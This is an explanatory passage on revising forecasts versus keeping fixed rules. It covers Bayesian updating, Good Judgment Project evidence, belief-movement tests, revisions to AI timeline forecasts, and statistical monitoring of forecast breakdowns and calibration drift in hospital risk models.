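A transport planner wants to know whether a new bridge will open on time. Of 100 comparable bridges, 40 did, so she starts at 40%. Every bridge has a safety inspection six months before its opening date. Of the 40 bridges that opened on time, 30 had passed it first time, and of the 60 that opened late, 20 had. So 30 of the 50 bridges that passed first time opened on time, and if hers passes, she should raise her forecast to 60%. Only 10 of the 50 that failed opened on time, so if hers fails, she should cut her forecast to 20%. She is applying Bayes' rule, and a Bayesian is someone whose beliefs always follow it.

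| Inspection | Share of bridges | Opened on time | Brier score if she stays at 40% | Brier score if she revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Failed | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 40% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Revising improves her average score by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point move. In general, the expected Brier gain from a correct revision equals the expected squared size of the revision. Irrelevant evidence produces no revision and no gain. Because a square can't be negative, correct revisions never worsen the score on average, though they can in individual cases. Of the 50 bridges that passed, 20 opened late, and she would have scored better on those by staying at 40%.

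The inspection also lets her discriminate between outcomes. Before it, she gave every bridge a 40% probability, so her AUC was 0.5. After it, her hit rate is 75% and her false-alarm rate is 33%, which gives an AUC of 0.71.

The fixed rule "60% after a pass, 20% after a failure" would score exactly as well as the planner, so none of this favours judgement over formulas. She does better than the rule only if she also uses evidence its author did not anticipate, such as the contractor going bankrupt.

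She also has to get the size of the revision roughly right. If she raises her forecast to 80% for bridges that pass inspection, her expected score on them is 0.28, the same as if she had never heard about the inspection. So a revision in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice as large as it should be. Overreacting in the same way to every case harms only calibration, but erratic overreaction also harms discrimination.

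### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on how people revise forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won it with volunteers who could change their probabilities at any time until a question resolved. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 of these forecasts on nearly 500 geopolitical questions.

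They measured three habits. Update frequency is the number of different forecasts a person gives on a question, including the first. Update size is the average gap between one forecast and the next different one. The confirmation rate is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous number. Someone who enters 25%, re-enters 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has an update frequency of 3, an average update size of 28 percentage points and a confirmation rate of 25%.

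The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions could not create a link between the two. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, double the scale used above, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

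An untrained forecaster with average habits has a predicted score of about 0.36. That improves to 0.33 for someone who makes 2.8 forecasts per question and worsens to 0.39 for someone who makes 1.1. Larger updates are linked to worse scores, and this link is equally strong. The predicted score is 0.33 for people who typically move 10 points and 0.39 for those who move 31. People who often re-entered their old numbers did slightly worse.

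The researchers also divided the forecasters into four groups and split each group's Brier score into its parts. "Discrimination" in the table is the resolution term from Murphy's formula, so a higher value is better.

| Typical updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
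| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best group beats the worst by 0.140, and discrimination accounts for 0.119 of that, or 85%. People who made small, frequent updates did better mainly because they were better at telling apart events that would and would not happen. Part of their lead comes from fresher information, because each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it. A comparison between a forecaster who keeps updating and one who doesn't has to allow for this.

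"Frequent" is also relative. The average participant made two forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one revision, although half the questions stayed open for 81 days or more. The tournament's top performers, whom the organisers called superforecasters, averaged 5.1 forecasts. Among them, the link between frequency and overall accuracy was about a third weaker, and in a sample of 175 it could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra revisions may shrink or even reverse. The study provides good evidence for revising sometimes, but much less evidence about revising every day.

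Some of the useful revisions needed no news. In 73% of the questions the researchers could classify, the outcome depended on timing and the status quo held. On a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, the probability should usually fall as the date approaches. An event with a steady daily risk and a 20% chance of happening within 90 days has only a 7% chance if it hasn't happened with 30 days left. A fixed formula could make that revision from the original forecast and the date. Such revisions can't fully explain why frequent updaters were more accurate, because they were also more accurate on the remaining questions, though only 165 people had answered enough of those to be included.

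### Which habits cause accuracy

People who made small updates were already more accurate on their first forecasts. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at first, but were well ahead by their last forecasts. This suggests that frequent revision adds information, while small revisions are mostly a sign that the forecaster began close to the right answer.

A simulation supports this reading of small updates. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates worsened the final Brier scores by as much as 4%, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%. Telling forecasters to make smaller updates would therefore have made their forecasts slightly less accurate, even though the people who naturally made small updates were the best forecasters.

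Frequent updaters also logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness, which confounds the link between how often they updated and how well they forecast. Their reading may explain much of their success, but it could improve their scores only if they also revised their forecasts.

The strongest causal evidence comes from a training experiment. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour's course on base rates, combining sources and updating. The course improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each season. Trained participants' updates were 12% smaller. They also made forecasts 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

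A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, attributed 29% of the training's benefit to smaller updates (95% interval 9% to 55%) and 17% to more frequent ones (−2% to 35%). Random assignment supports the claim that the training improved accuracy, but it doesn't establish these percentages, because nobody assigned update sizes at random. Learning about base rates could have improved people's first forecasts and left them with less to correct. The smaller updates would then be a result of accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues offer much the same explanation, which fits poorly with their statement that smaller updates boosted accuracy.

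The findings may not apply to people who adjust a formula's forecasts instead of their own. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others, in which experts adjusted statistical forecasts at work. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them, perhaps because the experts made many of the small ones only to look attentive.

### Overreaction, underreaction and the movement test

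In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most days bring only weak evidence on most questions, so someone who revises daily has many opportunities to overreact, and may still respond too little when strong evidence arrives.

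The wording of a question also affects how strongly people react to new information. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, showed participants one month of share-price growth for an imaginary firm. Growth averaged 100 at good firms and 0 at bad ones, with random variation around both. The researchers asked for the chance that the firm was good and, separately, for its expected growth next month. Both questions have the same correct number, because a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 70. Yet participants reacted too little in 61% of answers to the first question and too much in 54% of answers to the second.

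Shortcuts explain much of the gap. When forecasting growth, people treated the firm as certainly good or certainly bad in 20% of answers and repeated the latest month's figure in another 12%. Repeating the latest figure, known as the recency heuristic, worked well for forecasting flu. It works badly here because each month's growth varies independently around a fixed average, so an unusually high month doesn't make the next one high.

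Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the correct revision. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the sequence of probabilities a person states. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all revisions

uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. When a probability changes from *p* to *q*,

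(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's next probability equals her current one on average, because if she expected to raise or lower it, she would do so now. The average of *p* − *q* is therefore zero, and so is the average of the right-hand side. The same is true of each later revision and so of the whole sequence. When a question resolves, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast.

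For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, a Bayesian moves to 50%, while an overreactor moves to 70%.

| Tosses | Chance | Bayesian | Movement | Overreactor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 | 25% → 70% → 100% | 0.2925 |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 | 25% → 70% → 0% | 0.6925 |
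| Tails first | 50% | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 | | 0.2775 |

The Bayesian's average movement equals the initial uncertainty, while the overreactor's is 48% higher. Someone who underreacts and moves only to 35% after the first heads would average 0.1725, or 8% less than the initial uncertainty. The test needs many sequences because the overreactor can move less than the Bayesian in a single sequence, as in the first row, where both coins land heads.

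Passing the test doesn't prove that someone can forecast. A person who says 25% until both coins have landed also averages 0.1875, although his forecasts never distinguish one pair of tosses from another. But the test can detect faults that calibration misses. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest evidence. Her probabilities can be perfectly calibrated on every date and still swing far too much.

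Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteer forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave on 291 events. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Odds on sports matches at the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or 1% after the researchers removed very small trades. FanGraphs, a baseball website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from results in similar situations over roughly the previous ten years. Its estimates moved 7% too little. FanGraphs uses a fixed rule with a live input, and by this measure it was closer to rational updating than the average volunteer.

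The 20% excess can be consistent with the simulation in which forecasters would have gained slightly from larger updates, although the two seem to conflict. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who give too little weight to their earlier evidence move too much and yet end up less certain than they should be. Larger updates could then improve their final forecasts without reducing the excess movement. Atanasov and colleagues ran their own version of the movement test and found that people who made small updates came close to the Bayesian standard, while those who made large ones exceeded it by the most.

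### AI timelines that moved both ways

Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, usually called AI timelines, are a prominent example of forecasts revised in public. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, now aims to revise its forecasts every quarter. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

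In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. One reason was new data from the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by the time a skilled human would need. New models had continued a fast trend on this measure, and the forecasters cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

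The forecasters had revised in the opposite direction during 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their new dates fell between their original ones and those of late 2025. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. It titled its next update, dated 10 November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

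The forecasting website Metaculus has asked since 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI", which it defines as a single system that can pass a specified list of tests. The median forecast has moved both earlier and later over that time.

| Copy of the question | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
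| Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – |

These reversals prove neither open-mindedness nor confusion. A Bayesian's forecasts sometimes reverse too, as when one coin lands heads and the next lands tails. Even on a resolved question that started at 50%, movement must exceed 2.69 before Augenblick and Rabin's bound rules out Bayesian updating with 95% confidence. A 15-point revision adds only 0.0225, so reaching that threshold would take about 120 of them. Steady revisions in one direction are no more informative. If a single gaffe would lose a candidate the election, a rational forecaster should raise the candidate's chances slightly on every day without one.

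Median dates are even harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, is likely under some process, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. A median date with no latest possible value has the same problem. A proper test would need many forecasters' probabilities on many questions with fixed dates, such as the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

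A median forecast also moves later as time passes without the event. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a little over a third of their probability on dates before late July 2026. Since the event didn't happen by then, removing that portion and scaling up the rest proportionally moves the median to roughly the first half of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. Forecasters may therefore have believed that the year's news had brought the event closer, even though the change in the median looks like growing pessimism. The 2029 estimate relies on interpolating between the published quartiles, and the crowd also changed as new people joined.

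### Effort, inconsistency and auditing

Continuous reforecasting takes work that a fixed rule does not. The 515 volunteers in the tournament's main analysis attempted an average of 113 questions each but revised their forecasts on only 43 of them. An organisation that wants up-to-date forecasts on all its questions must have forecasters check them on many days when nothing relevant has happened, or accept that some of the forecasts it treats as current are months old.

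Forecasters can also change their answer by rethinking a question, without learning anything new. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then examined his numbers more closely, corrected himself, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Such corrections may improve a forecast, but an outsider who sees only the dates cannot tell whether a change came from rethinking or from new evidence.

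The hardest problem with continuous revision is auditing the forecasts. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods to its extrapolation of METR's measure, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It also specified that its forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them. Differences between the April and August dates may therefore reflect both changes of opinion and a change in the question. The group also dropped some older predictions when it updated its assessment of how *AI 2027* was faring.

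Even changing which forecast a website displays can look like a revision. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected to substantial errors in press reports about their changing dates. To reduce the confusion, they made the project's website show results from Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's. A returning visitor would have seen different dates even if neither man had changed his mind.

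The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons and many of its parameters, so readers can trace these changes more easily than with most forecasters. It is still hard to say what a good or bad result would prove. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates, but the same small group chose the inputs to all three and acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. The group had also changed its method by August, so if the April 2026 forecast turns out well, that will be evidence for the earlier version.

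## The case for monitoring a rule and replacing it when it fails

The council with the dredged river can keep its rule of evacuating at five metres, record the rule's errors, and change it only on a signal fixed in advance. This is an alternative to keeping the rule permanently or letting forecasters decide afresh each morning. Before the season starts, the council decides which errors count, how large they must grow to trigger a change, and who then changes what. This prevents people from dropping the rule after one embarrassing miss or continuing to excuse it after ten. Outsiders can still check the forecasts between changes.

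Whether this works depends on how quickly the errors reveal a failing rule, and on whether they show what has gone wrong with it.

### Watching accuracy instead of coefficients

Classic econometric tests for structural breaks check whether a model's coefficients have changed. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) recommends testing forecasting performance instead, because a change in coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

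Suppose the council forecasts each morning's river level from the previous day's rain, and its errors centre on zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The average squared error is 25. If the weather becomes more erratic and the standard deviation rises to 7 cm, the average rises to 49, although the link between rain and river level has not changed. Suppose instead that dredging makes the forecasts 3 cm too high on average, while better gauges cut the standard deviation to 4 cm. The average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the same as before.

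The dredging case also shows a limit of Rossi's advice. Subtracting 3 cm from every forecast would cut the average to 16, so a rule can need correction even when its performance has not declined.

Forecasts that people regularly revise also need monitoring. Rossi plots US inflation forecasts from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants rely heavily on judgement. Both were too low through the 1970s and then too high for two decades.

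### The forecast-breakdown test

Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, turned this idea into a formal test. A breakdown, in their sense, means that a model forecasts significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. In the working version of the paper, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) start by computing a "surprise loss" for each new forecast:

surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss in the fitting period

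The loss is usually the squared error. If the model still works as expected, the surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where *n* is the number of new forecasts and σ̂ measures how variable the losses are. For a frozen rule, in the simplest case, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the new losses multiplied by √(1 + n/m), where *m* is the number of observations in the fitting period. The multiplier is there because the fitting-period average is itself uncertain. If losses on neighbouring days resemble each other, σ̂ has to allow for that as well. A value of *t* above 1.645 signals a breakdown at the 5% level.

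Suppose the council fitted its rule to 200 mornings, with an average squared error of 25. Over the next 100 mornings the average is 36, and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 50. Then σ̂ = 50 × √1.5 = 61.2, and t = 10 × 11 / 61.2 = 1.80, which counts as a breakdown.

Part of that excess may arise only because fitting a rule makes its errors in the fitting period artificially small. Giacomini and Rossi correct for this by subtracting 2 × (√n / m) × σ² × k from the numerator, where σ² is the variance of the noise and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. With two parameters and a variance of 25, the correction is 5, which lowers *t* from 1.80 to 1.72, still high enough to indicate a breakdown.

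Refitting a rule on new data makes breakdowns harder to detect, because the bad months enter the fitting period and raise the average loss against which later losses are judged. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, therefore test only frozen forecasts, even though a frozen model may not be the most accurate. Someone who uses a refitted rule can get the same benefit by keeping a frozen copy for testing. Kreye and Sibbertsen also search over possible break dates instead of assuming one. They found that the 2021 energy crisis made forecasts of European electricity prices break down, while the American results were mixed.

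A test that compares two long averages can miss a temporary failure. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, imagines a method that works well from the mid-1980s, fails from 2007 to 2012 and then recovers. The five bad years may not raise the average for their half of the sample enough to trigger the test, although any forecaster who had known about them would have reconsidered the method.

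### Comparing a rule with a rival over time

The breakdown test compares a rule's performance with its own past performance, but choosing between a fixed rule and continuous reforecasting requires comparing the two on the same cases. The Diebold-Mariano test does this by taking the difference between their losses on each case and dividing the average difference by its standard error.

An average over the whole period can hide a change in which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose a rule's Brier score is 0.04 better than a panel's for twenty quarters and 0.04 worse for the next twenty. The average difference is zero, so the test detects no difference, though anyone choosing between them today should prefer the panel. Giacomini and Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test repeats the calculation over a moving window and uses the largest result in either direction. Because this result is the most extreme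 of many, the cut-off must be higher than for a single test.

The window has to be long enough to give a reliable average and short enough to isolate the change. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) reports that windows of a tenth of the sample distort the false-alarm rate, while longer windows miss more changes.

They also show that a brief, enormous shock can prevent both tests from finding a significant difference. If one difference *D* is much larger than all the others in a sample of *T*, the average is about D/T and the standard deviation about D/√T. The test statistic is then √T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1, which is never significant, however large *D* is. The Covid recession had this effect on a comparison between professional estimates of current US GDP and a naive benchmark. The tests favoured the professionals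 when Iacone and colleagues left out the Covid period, but not when they included it.

They advise excluding such episodes from the main comparison and using separate tests designed for short crises. These tests matter a great deal because a council buys flood forecasts for the few worst mornings.

### A running sum of errors

These tests suit a finished record. Repeating them every morning makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. With ten evenly spaced tests on accumulating data, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%.

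Factories met this problem long ago, and in the 1950s the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up errors as they arrive, subtracts a small allowance each time, and never falls below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the shift the user wants to detect. The council wants to detect when forecasts have become 5 cm too high, so it subtracts 2.5 cm each morning. It sets the alarm at 20 cm. In the table, an error is the forecast minus the actual level, and the dredgers finish after the fourth morning.

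| Morning | Error (cm) | Running sum (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 11 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 19.0 |
| 9 | −1 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 23.0 |

The alarm comes on the tenth morning, six forecasts after the dredging. The largest error, 11 cm, is 2.2 standard deviations, so a council that waited for an error of three standard deviations would have had no alarm yet. This sum responds only to forecasts that are too high. A second sum with the signs reversed covers forecasts that are too low, and a sum of surprise losses covers errors that grow in both directions.

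A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. For independent errors that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm level | Mornings between false alarms | Mornings to detect a 5 cm shift | Mornings to detect a 2.5 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 20 cm | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 25 cm | 940 | 10 | 38 |

Raising the alarm level by 5 cm makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection of the larger shift by only two mornings, but it delays detection of small shifts much more. Errors in river level forecasts tend to stay in the same direction for days at a time, which would make false alarms more common than the table indicates.

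A forecaster who listened to the engineers would have corrected the rule on the day the dredging finished, while the monitor needed six more forecasts. Monitoring has the advantage when nobody announces the change. Giacomini and Rossi (2005) partly address the delay by looking for conditions that have preceded large surprise losses, which a forecaster can watch for before errors accumulate. They found some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation from unemployment, and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy.

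### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if the rule never fails. Tests based on e-values can limit the chance of ever giving one. An e-value can be understood as the result of a bet against the rule.

A sceptic starts with £1 and bets her money against the rule each morning, at odds that would be fair if the rule still worked. If it does still work, she cannot expect to make money, whatever her strategy and whenever she stops. Suppose she plans to stop if she reaches £20, and has probability *p* of getting there. Her expected final wealth is then at least £20 × *p*, but it can't exceed the £1 she started with, so *p* is at most 1 in 20. Her current wealth is the e-value. Raising an alarm when it reaches £20 therefore keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often she looks.

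For the river, one such bet multiplies her money each morning by *e* raised to the power (error − 2.5) / 5. If errors still follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm, this factor averages exactly 1. Over the ten mornings in the table, her £1 falls to 7p in the four before the dredging, then grows 99-fold in the next six to reach £7.39, which is not enough for an alarm.

The CUSUM gave an alarm on the same data because resetting the sum to zero in effect chooses, in hindsight, the starting date that looks worst for the rule. The sceptic can't do that, but she can divide her money in advance among the possible starting dates. If she sets aside 10p for each of the ten mornings and starts betting it that morning, she finishes with about £30, which is enough to raise an alarm. A monitor meant to run for years has to divide the money among more starting dates, so keeping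 its guarantee delays the alarm somewhat.

Bets can also test probability forecasts. The invented threshold rule from earlier forecasts 36% above its line and 4% below it. A sceptic who thinks the true frequency above the line has fallen to 20% multiplies her money by 0.20/0.36 = 0.56 after each event and by 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 after each non-event. If 36% is right, the average factor is 0.36 × 0.56 + 0.64 × 1.25 = 1. If she starts with £1 and sees 10 events in 50 cases above the line, she ends with £21.

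### Finding out which part has failed

The sceptic has shown that 36% is too high, but not why. The event may have become rarer in all cases, leaving the indicator as useful as before, or the indicator may have stopped working, so that cases below the line now carry the same 20% risk as cases above it. Her winnings on cases above the line would grow equally fast either way.

Monitoring the Brier score would be worse, because it also depends on how hard the cases are to predict. The invented rule's score improved when events became half as common, so an alarm triggered by a worsening score would have missed the faulty probabilities. The score worsened when every case crossed the threshold, so the same alarm would have gone off even though the probabilities were still right.

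Two further checks separate these possibilities. One is to compute AUC for each period. The other is a recalibration regression, which uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

Calibrated forecasts have an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope of 1 with a negative intercept means the forecasts are too high throughout. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope of 0 means they carry no information. Medical researchers also report the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities.

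| Period for the frozen rule | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Events half as common | 0.75 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Every case above the line | 0.50 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Indicator no longer informative | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.00 |

The observed-to-expected ratio is perfect in both periods even when the rule has lost all discrimination. The regression identifies the useless indicator but can't be run when every case gets the same forecast. Neither check therefore replaces AUC.

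A fall in AUC is hard to interpret because AUC can also fall when cases become more alike. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 heart disease models on new patients. The models' median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but it was 0.68 after adjusting for differences between the groups of patients. About a third of the apparent decline therefore occurred because the new patients were more alike.

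All of these checks need many events. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. If 6% of patients develop a condition, a hospital system will have 100 cases after roughly 1,700 admissions. It would take centuries to observe 100 recessions, and the failed recession signal of 2022 adds one case.

### Risk scores that aged in hospitals

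Hospital records contain some of the best evidence on how fixed rules perform over time. EuroSCORE estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) compared its predictions with outcomes in 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against a predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, against a predicted 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from roughly three-quarters to 0.37, yet AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline.

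The average predicted and actual death rates moved apart because surgeons were operating on older patients, whom EuroSCORE rated as riskier, while surgery was becoming safer. An average surgeon who compared her results with the score's predictions in 2011 would have looked outstanding, but the score would still have been almost as useful for deciding which patients to review first.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in seven models that predict sudden kidney failure in hospital patients, reported in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They fitted the models to patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. AUC stayed at about 0.75, but every model overpredicted risk more and more as the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average forecast had stayed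 at 7.7%, the drop in incidence alone would have lowered the ratio of observed to expected cases to 0.8.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that random forests and neural networks, which can fit complicated patterns, lost calibration more slowly than regressions. In Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, a neural network that predicted deaths within 30 days stayed calibrated for seven years. These findings fit poorly with the view that simple rules stay reliable longest, but they concern only calibration, since all the models kept their discrimination.

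Discrimination doesn't always last so well, but it is more likely to last if a rule's indicator is directly connected with the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that found hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. Its AUC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients with similar characteristics and hospital procedures, including the same type of scanner. Much of the model's apparent skill came from differences in which patients hospitals send to which machines, and that skill could disappear if a hospital reorganised its X-ray department. Age and the urgency of an operation, by contrast, are likely to go on affecting a patient's chances of survival.

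### Recalibrating, refitting and replacing

If AUC holds and only the intercept has moved, the simplest repair is to shift every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale. In the invented example, the intercept is −0.81, so the repair divides all the odds by 2.25, which turns 36% into 20% and 4% into just under 2%. If the slope has moved too, the repair also multiplies the log-odds by a second number. Neither repair restores lost discrimination.

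A rule's AUC can stay stable while the relationships between its indicators and the outcome change. Hickey also fitted a heart-surgery model whose coefficients could vary over time. Its intercept fell steadily, in line with falling mortality. The weight on the urgency of the operation hardly changed, but poor function of the heart's left ventricle came to add less risk than the frozen model assumed. Recalibration would correct the average forecast but still overestimate the risk for patients with poor ventricular function relative to other patients, and correcting that requires refitting the coefficients. Replacing the rule makes sense when its AUC has fallen for comparable cases and refitting the same indicators does not restore it.

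A replacement rule may not stay accurate either. Surgeons developed EuroSCORE II because its predecessor had lost calibration. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery: trends in population characteristics and the performance of the EuroSCORE II over time* covers 103,404 operations in the Netherlands, where the new score also predicted too many deaths. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods, while AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89.

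Acting on forecasts can also make a good rule look bad. If doctors treat the patients a score flags, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill than the score predicted. Van Calster and colleagues warn that nobody can then observe what would have happened without treatment. A hospital that lowers its forecasts to match the lower illness rate may withdraw the care that kept patients well. Before changing a rule, its owner needs to find out whether people's responses to it caused the errors.

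The size of a repair is also uncertain. In the six mornings after the dredging, the council's forecasts were 6.3 cm too high on average, with a standard error of 2 cm. Because an alarm is more likely after unusually large errors, 6.3 cm probably overstates the true shift. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*, deal with this by combining two forecasts after each detected break, one fitted to the whole record and one fitted only to the data since the break. They tested the method on hourly demand for deliveries in 294 parts of the UK. In the year after the first Covid lockdown began, a naive rule with no parameters did 20% worse than their method on average. Exponential smoothing did only 1% worse, although its standard version has no alarm. A simple rule that always gives recent data more weight may therefore provide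 much of the benefit of detecting breaks.

### How sensitive the alarm should be

The right alarm level depends on the consequences of a false alarm. For a delivery company, a false alarm wastes some computing time. Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, forecast demand every 15 minutes in 32 London boroughs and retrained their models only when recent forecast losses differed from those of the last stable period. This method was more accurate than a standard method for detecting breaks, mainly because it retrained more often, and it took much less computing than retraining daily. The choice of monitoring procedure mattered more than the choice of forecasting algorithm.

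A false alarm that the evacuation rule has failed is more disruptive for a council, because every change to the rule reopens the argument with the hotel owners. The council should set a higher alarm level and accept that it will detect failures later, unless the rule is missing floods. Missed floods and needless evacuations do different amounts of harm, so the running sums for forecasts that are too low and too high can have different alarm levels.

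Many organisations update on a schedule instead of checking whether a rule has failed. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) argue that annual or twice-yearly updates are not enough, because performance sometimes deteriorates quickly between them. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) therefore built a system that monitors calibration, described in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*. *Validation is not enough: Longitudinal evidence of post-deployment fragility in clinical AI systems* supports monitoring calibration, because it deteriorated earlier and more than discrimination did. Missing or late input data often gave an even earlier warning, and a hospital can monitor its inputs without waiting for patient outcomes.

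An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may show that the rule still works. If the river has merely become more erratic, the rule's forecast of tomorrow's level may still be the best available, as Giacomini and Rossi (2005) point out for loss functions that penalize forecasts equally for being too high or too low. The council should then keep the forecast and widen the margin of error around it.

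### Where the three positions disagree

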